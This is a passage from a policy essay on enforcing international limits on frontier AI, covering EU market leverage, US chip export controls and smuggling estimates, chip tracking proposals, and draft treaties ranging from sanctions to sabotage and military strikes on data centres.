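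AI models resemble both the port and the app stores. A developer usually trains one set of weights for all its customers, so safety tests done for Europe help everyone who uses the model. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who study AI governance, predicted in 2022 that at least parts of the Act would have a Brussels effect for similar reasons. But a developer can vary filters and features by country, or not offer the model in some countries.

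Several foreign developers have withheld products from the EU, mostly because of privacy and competition law. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world that May, and launched it there in July after talks with the Irish regulator. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models denied rights to companies and individuals based in the EU, although they could still copy the weights.

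OpenAI, Google and Apple all came back, so they evidently considered the European market worth some effort. The Italian case is the clearest evidence that market access can change a developer's conduct. However, the changes required little of the companies, and Europeans went without the products in the meantime. The Commission would find it harder to carry out a threat to ban a much better model if European hospitals, programmers and security teams depended on it.

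The Commission's control over sales also gives it little control over training. It can set conditions on how companies train models they want to sell in Europe. Signatories of the code of practice, for instance, promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But a developer that finds a condition too expensive can train the model anyway and sell it elsewhere. In the example above, the threat of losing the EU market would stop a training run only if the developer valued the run at less than the €4 billion a year it earns there.

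A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo reports that researchers commonly believe a developer's best models at any given time are often internal. Some of these models help build their successors. This is among the uses that worry safety researchers most, and a ban on sales would not stop it.

### Pressure from Washington

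The developers' home government may also punish the EU for enforcing its rules. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned investigations to add to the tension. Stan reports that Trump threatened tariffs after an EU fine on Google. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw much of the EU's digital law, from entering the United States.

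The Commission's new powers still started on schedule. The EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Many European companies had also asked for that delay, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed.

The EU is much better able to withstand retaliation than Antigua was in its gambling dispute, but it relies on the United States for its defence and most of its AI chips. In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Losing those chips would cost the EU far more than it could collect from any fine on a developer.

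## Export controls on AI chips

The United States can threaten Europe's chip supply because frontier AI developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Since October 2022, it has used this power mainly against China. American export controls deny Chinese companies the best AI chips and the machines for making them, without a treaty, an inspectorate or force abroad.

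### A few suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but has other companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies can do this. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print tiny circuits on silicon.

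A country that wanted to be fully independent would have to replace nearly all of these companies. *The Closing Window* points out that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, and urges governments to keep the supply chain concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could even halt production of new chips if they had to, because there are so few plants to close.

Withholding chips requires no force, since the seller can keep them. But most of the companies involved would rather sell. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The companies hold back because their governments forbid the sales, so the embargo depends on domestic law in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

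The United States also applies its law to foreigners who resell American chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller without the host government's help. Arresting a reseller requires extradition, and checking its records may be impractical unless the host government helps. The Match Act, a bill on chip-making equipment, would go further. American officials would first negotiate with allies, and the administration would then impose controls on the allies' companies even if the allies had not agreed.

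### Four years of changing rules

The first broad controls, in October 2022, stopped exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that a chip fell under the ban only if it met several conditions at once. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800, which were almost the same chips with slower connections between chips. After the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rules. The policy has since changed direction several times.

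| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on exporting the A100, H100 and similar chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to more chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion" rule, limiting exports to many more countries | Tighter on paper; never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Administration abandons the AI Diffusion rule | Looser |
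| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of revenue for the US government | Looser |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | H200 sales to China allowed case by case, with a 25% charge | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for renting large clusters to Chinese companies and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

Trade and money drove much of the loosening. The 15 percent deal covered both Nvidia and its rival AMD and divided Congress, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). The consultancy Rhodium Group notes that the administration presented the H20 reversal as a bargaining chip with China. Rhodium also reads the reversal as an implicit admission that China had its own leverage, including licences for critical raw materials.

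The H200, which came next, is much more capable than the H20. The law firm Pillsbury explains that officials used to refuse such licences by default but now judge each application separately. Because the American Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the chips first enter the United States for laboratory testing, and the government charges an import tariff on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get almost a million H200s this way, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. By November 2026, however, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

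Chinese developers could not buy the best chips, but they could generally rent them in other countries' data centres. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At their peak speed, that many chips would take five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a real training run would probably take more than a year. The rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than a frontier developer would want.

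The rule also covers chips that are already installed, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foreign data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer needs American permission even for chips it has owned for years. The rule may be legally weak, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), because BIS had treated cloud computing as outside its rules and had asked Congress for a law that would let it control remote access, but issued the rule without one.

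### How many chips reach China anyway

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate for the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because many of the allegations are unproven, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the missing chips. This gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China, where journalists have counted dozens, by their likely sales. With an allowance for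 buyers who avoid dealers, this gave 700,000.

The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about what share of smuggled chips investigators find. The true total is near the bottom of Epoch's range if they find 80 percent and near the top if they find 10 percent. Earlier estimates by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk were lower but overlapped with Epoch's. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the three estimates are not fully independent.

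| Period | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS; 13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk; 176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk; 194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Customs records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest American indictment, so this route alone could account for a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

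Smuggling grew partly because the controls made it more profitable. Epoch links the growth in 2025 to the H20 ban, which cut off legal sales of a chip that Chinese companies had been buying in large quantities. Reselling banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise. Outside China, chips often pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows, or has deliberately avoided knowing, that the chips are going somewhere forbidden.

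Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the chips were a smuggler's only cost, then by the break-even formula for slaving voyages, the authorities would have to seize between a third and a half of all shipments to make smuggling unprofitable. Epoch thinks they detect a quarter, but they probably seize far less, because they discover many shipments only after the chips have gone. The threat of prison also deters smuggling, but mainly by people whom American prosecutors can reach.

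On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He said the problem was far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying earlier by swearing there was no evidence of smuggling. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) includes her opening statement.

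Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that the Justice Department is investigating. Press reports suggest it imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than inspectors later found at its sites. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. According to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to the company in June 2025, and Huang said he learned of the decision only later. Senators found this hard to believe.

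Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. It also shows the weakness of relying on the seller to detect violations, because Nvidia earned money from every chip whether or not it later went to China. Representative Brian Mast, who questioned the general counsel the day before, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

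### Registries, location checks and licences

BIS has little idea where most chips are after they are sold. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips cryptographically over mobile networks, notes that investigators in recent prosecutions had to work out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later. Researchers have suggested three main ways to find out sooner.

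The simplest way to track exported chips is a registry, a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows how many chips exporters have shipped, but most buyers don't have to report what they still hold. With a registry, inspectors could compare the list with the chips in a data centre, as nuclear inspectors do with fuel. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could also pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more would be a small burden. The registry needs no new technology, but it would have gaps wherever foreign governments and resellers refused to report.

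Location verification would let the chip itself provide the evidence. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres of that server. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The method therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

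Location checks work only once a chip is installed and connected, so they miss chips that disappear in transit. A determined state might also defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the chip's secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald still rate location checks as highly effective when inspectors follow up suspicious results, since the checks would at least make evasion more expensive.

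The most ambitious idea is to build licences into a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. The chip would run only while it held a valid, digitally signed licence, which the owner would have to keep renewing. The issuer could then stop a data centre in another country by declining to renew its licences. This would come closer to coercive capability than the other two ideas, but it is also the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that most verification tools need years of research before they can be used. It estimates, however, that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on processor, which would monitor or restrict an AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

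Buyers would also have reason to refuse such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A government that believed the United States could switch off its data centres might prefer a slower chip from another supplier.

### What Congress is about to require

Three bills on chip exports were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, the committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on the day of Huang's hearing to include them in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. One of the three is the Match Act. Another is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It would also restrict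 Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

The third, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect diversion of every advanced AI chip that goes abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법* (2026) reports that this version did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises it for allowing periodic inspections, which need not be unannounced, instead of tracking, and for giving the department up to a year to act. Both criticisms are reasonable, though the department could choose the stricter methods and move faster.

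Nvidia's industry association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for government audits.

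A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. British naval officers had a similar incentive, since they earned prize money for capturing slave ships.

### How much the controls held China back

By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and 3 percent of the world's. China therefore had roughly 9 percent of the world total, and would have had about 6 percent without smuggling. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The controls were probably an important reason for the low share, since Chinese companies had the money to buy more chips and evidently wanted to.

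Chinese models have not fallen behind nearly as far. Amodei, who supports strict controls, estimates that the American lead is usually no more than six to twelve months. Huang, who wants to sell to China, told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China down. Both have a commercial interest in the debate, and neither can say how large the American lead would have been without the controls. A lead of a few months may also matter more when models improve quickly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

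China's own production is growing from a low base. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 chips of the 910 series, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's comparison with the H200 implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million high-end chips in 2026. Memory seems to be one of the main bottlenecks. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2025) reported that China pressed the United States during trade talks to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

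The controls may also speed up this growth by guaranteeing customers for Huawei. After the United States allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. If China eventually builds a complete supply chain, withholding Western chips will no longer be much of a penalty.

### A safety rule or a national advantage

None of the controls on China requires a developer to test its models, report accidents or stop a dangerous training run, and careful Chinese developers face the same restrictions as reckless ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the aim as pushing China back while the United States moves towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Asia Society describes the policy under President Biden as keeping as large a lead as possible. The H200 licences gave the American government a share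 of the proceeds, and the November rule depends on where a customer's parent company is based.

If a developer loses access to American chips whether or not it follows a safety rule, the threat of losing them gives it no additional reason to comply. The United States has shown that it can seriously hinder foreign developers with export controls, but it has not yet offered to lift the controls in exchange for safer conduct.

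The controls would be difficult to use this way after the United States has spent four years using them to stay ahead of China. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to limit AI as another attempt to hold China back. The controls also push China to build a separate supply chain, which would give a future inspectorate more factories to watch. *The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, which would make them harder to include in a later agreement.

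Supporters reply that China would have less reason to accept limits if it already had all the chips it wanted. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this a "strategy of leverage", in which the United States uses AI exports to win concessions. It counts promoters of international safety standards among the strategy's supporters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that if export controls keep most chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to join an agreement for it to work.

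Beijing's request for HBM shows that the controls give the United States leverage. They also did not rule out all cooperation. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts that in November 2024, while the controls were in force, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That statement was non-binding and required little of either side. A limit on training would require much more, and China would want to know what it would get in return. The United States has so far traded access to chips for revenue and progress in trade talks, and each time it relaxes the controls for those reasons, it has less left to offer for a safety agreement.

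## Draft AI treaties and their answers to a violation

The United States has not offered China chips in exchange for safer conduct, but several draft treaties propose that kind of exchange. Most would first respond to a violation with questions, inspections and the loss of trade. They differ on what should happen if a government continues the violation despite these measures. No state has adopted any of the drafts, so there is no record yet of how a developer or a government would react.

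### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at all intellectual work, and MIRI expects it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

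The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit and published the weights of many. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

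Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they need to reach the approval threshold is

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

A hidden cluster just under the size limit would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could train small models but would be slow to train a prohibited one.

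Better algorithms would make these thresholds less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²², so its developer would not have to report it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

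The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025 its drafters did not think those models could do much to advance AI research, but they warned that models able to automate it would need controls on use as well as on training. AI now writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a treaty signed today would probably need both kinds of control.

States that do not join the treaty would get no AI chips or machines for making them. They would need the coalition's permission even to buy ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre technology, which dates from about 2011, or anything newer. MIRI suggests also banning imports of their AI services. Members would share access to the coalition's supervised clusters. MIRI expects the chips that non-members already own to wear out or become obsolete.

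MIRI acknowledges that non-parties could do damage in the meantime. Members would have to pay to monitor them, their companies could undercut careful ones, and a few researchers who moved there could take scarce skills with them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise argues that a ban has to be international because a developer can usually get around a local one by moving. The MIRI draft would therefore bar citizens of member states from funding, teaching or supervising banned research, even abroad.

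A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time. These terms address Barrett's complaint that penalties for cheating are useless if the cheater can simply withdraw. But a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to give up its hardware first, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty shows how hard it is to keep a state in.

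### When the violator has a veto

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. An executive council could then order an inspection, and inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

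The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres and any finding against itself.

The two countries would have more control over declared training. Under the draft, inspectors from both countries must approve in writing every run that crosses the lower threshold, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that requirement. A Chinese inspector in Texas could stop a run by declining to sign. The requirement is a strong check on honest developers but does nothing about undeclared runs.

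The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a similar treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with a different council. This council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can order an inspection. The other members could outvote the United States or China, though it is doubtful that either would then open a military data centre to inspectors. Both drafts let the inspected country reject individual inspectors.

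If the council is deadlocked, both drafts let individual states act. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty, may take protective action, including hacking the project, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and in the MIRI version the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own strike.

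The drafts base this power on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The drafts have members promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but a non-party would not have made that promise. Sir William Scott made much the same objection in 1817, when he ruled that Britain could not search French slave ships without a treaty allowing it.

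Scher and colleagues also mention ways to shut down a violator without bombing it. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each disable the other's clusters, or fit new chips with locks that disable them unless several governments keep renewing a licence. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would let the parties coerce each other with less risk of war than an air strike. The draft omits them because they go beyond the minimum, although it lists remote shutdown by the council among possible tools for monitoring chips. Secure versions might take two to five years to develop. China, which summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, would presumably insist on an equally reliable switch for American chips.

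### A coalition of middle powers

Because the United States and China may never agree to lead such a treaty, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that other countries start without them. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of the world's population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Without India or China, reaching the population threshold would take a very large number of countries.

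Members would adopt a verification system such as MIRI's. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country outside the system pursued more dangerous research, the members would respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix the red lines and the penalties in advance, so the target would know what to expect. Because all members would apply each penalty together, the target would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

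Under the plan, members would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and could claim a right to use force in self-defense before the research succeeded. They could probably act on that claim against a small country with a few thousand chips. A threat to attack the United States or China is much less believable, because carrying it out could start a war with a nuclear power that the middle powers would expect to lose.

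Members could carry out the trade measures more easily, because a country doesn't need its own frontier developer to withhold lithography machines or memory chips. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control much of what both superpowers need. But all four depend on the United States for their defence, the Netherlands through NATO. For similar reasons, Antigua did not use the trade penalty it won against the United States. Acting together would protect members from being singled out, but each would still have to give up its own trade with the United States or China.

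Timing is a further problem, as the plan's summary acknowledges. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance, and even complete isolation may not stop it. The coalition would therefore need to act early, when the danger looks remote and voters have the least reason to accept an expensive embargo. The plan aims for a growing coalition to make staying out increasingly costly, until one superpower joins to put pressure on the other.

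### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, assume that rivals will not trust each other. They argue that a state which tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might first spy on the project and secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. They think something like this already deters states, and that governments can make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

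The arrangement has no treaty, inspectorate or fixed compute threshold, so there is no council to deadlock. Each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

Critics, including researchers at the RAND Corporation, doubt the comparison between threatened sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, using intelligence about what is happening inside a building. There is also no agreed way to tell when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. A government that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide its data centres, bury them or keep spare ones.

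Sabotage may also only delay development. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched uranium to 60 percent. An AI developer with a backup copy of its weights could resume as soon as it had working chips. A delay of months might be valuable in a close race, but the attacker would have to keep finding new ways to get in.

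### Reaching companies and people

Bombing a data centre punishes a country for what a few hundred people may be doing. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce suggests learning from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Most arms-control bodies deal with governments, but a cap on compute would mainly restrict companies and researchers.

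In particular, Pearce would borrow complementarity, the principle that the court steps in only when national courts are unwilling or unable to act, and the duty of the court's members to cooperate across borders. That duty would be useful when a company, its staff and its data centres are in different countries. Pearce also wants to stop companies from doing prohibited work in a lax country and selling the result in a strict one, which an individual regulator would find hard to detect.

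Using the ICC has limits, most of which Pearce concedes. The court cannot try companies, many people would consider the crimes it tries far worse than an oversized training run, and governments are unlikely to put AI development under a criminal court. The court also has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. The Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte on an ICC warrant in March 2025, but six months earlier Mongolia had welcomed Vladimir Putin, whom it was supposed to arrest. The United States, China and Russia are not members.

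Even so, the threat of arrest might work better on AI researchers than on presidents. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Many of them could work elsewhere and would not want to give up foreign travel. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move to a country outside the treaty to continue banned work, and its draft raises the possibility of making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. The threat of arrest would do little to deter scientists on a secret state project, who may not be free to travel anyway.

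Other proposals rely on measures much milder than prison or force. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company governance above a compute threshold, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" to back them by extending existing export controls into a non-proliferation system for advanced chips. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* in *Just Security*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such an audit trail would also give a court or regulator evidence to act on.

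| Proposal | Threshold | Who detects | Who responds | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval above 10²² | US and Chinese inspectors, spies, whistleblowers | US–China council by consensus, or any member alone | Military strikes on AI hardware |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | The same | A new international agency and members' intelligence services | 15-seat council by majority, or any member alone | Military strikes on AI hardware |
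| *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* | Agreed red lines for AI research | A verification system such as MIRI's | All members together | Economic isolation, then claimed self-defence |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A rival's bid for dominance | Rivals' spies | Any rival | Attacks on data centres |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold | Auditors and safety institutes | Safety institutes | Order to pause |
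| Belfield | National rules based on compute | National regulators and an international agency | Regulators and chip exporters | Denial of chips |
| Pearce | For example, a global compute cap | National authorities with international oversight | National courts first, then an international body | Penalties on companies or people |

### Whether a ban needs the threat of force

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, argues that members may have to use military force against a state that presses ahead despite the ban, and should say so in advance to avoid miscalculation. Scher and colleagues include the threat in their draft treaty for a similar reason. They add that stating it explicitly lets the parties limit it and may deter leaders who mistakenly think superintelligence would serve them.

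The deterrence condition from the first section supports them, because a government that expects to gain permanent dominance will value it more than almost any trade it could lose. A treaty that stops at sanctions can restrain governments that weigh gains and losses in the usual way, but not one that thinks it is about to achieve that dominance.

Opponents can point out, as Chayes and Chayes did, that states mostly keep treaties even without a threat of punishment. Their best evidence is the treaties that cut American and Soviet missiles, which required large changes from both countries and had no penalties. But a decades-long ban on AI training would require a larger change than almost any treaty that states have kept without such a threat.

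The danger of war is the more serious objection. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory. Supporters of a ban reply that an unrestrained race is dangerous too, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence makes a great-power war more likely. The risk of war under an enforced ban therefore has to be compared with the risk in an unrestrained race, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

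Scher and colleagues and the book's website both cite the American attack on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium in the same war. A similar loss would be worse for the MIRI treaty, which relies on having inspectors in the data centres all the time. If one strike led a government to expel them, nobody could easily tell what the rest of its chips were doing.

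The threat could also make governments less willing to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consolidating chips because this makes them easier to monitor and disable, but a defence ministry would see that as a reason to scatter them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in their 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences, which left each open to the other's missiles. But each could still hit back after an attack, whereas a country that had lost its data centres might fear falling behind for good.

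A threat of force is therefore most credible against a country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, and sanctions would also be most likely to work against such a country. Between the United States and China, an explicit clause on force may add little to the threat that already exists, and it could reduce both governments' support for the treaty.

### Shared fear and different estimates

Force would matter less if all governments believed that superintelligence would kill their own citizens. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website that leaders who believed this would keep to a ban out of fear for their own lives. Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its owner too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to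 test the common assumption that a pause is against a state's interest.

An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −5, a catastrophe at −100, and a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0. Let q be its own estimate of the chance that building it ends in catastrophe. If its rival holds back, the value of building alone is

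10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

This is positive only if q is below about 9 percent. If the rival builds anyway, the government faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins the race. Joining gives it an even chance of winning, so joining is worth 7.5 × (1 − q) more than staying out.

| Government's estimate of catastrophe | Value of building if the rival holds back | Gain from joining if the rival builds |
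|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | +7.1 |
| 10% | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| 25% | −17.5 | +5.6 |

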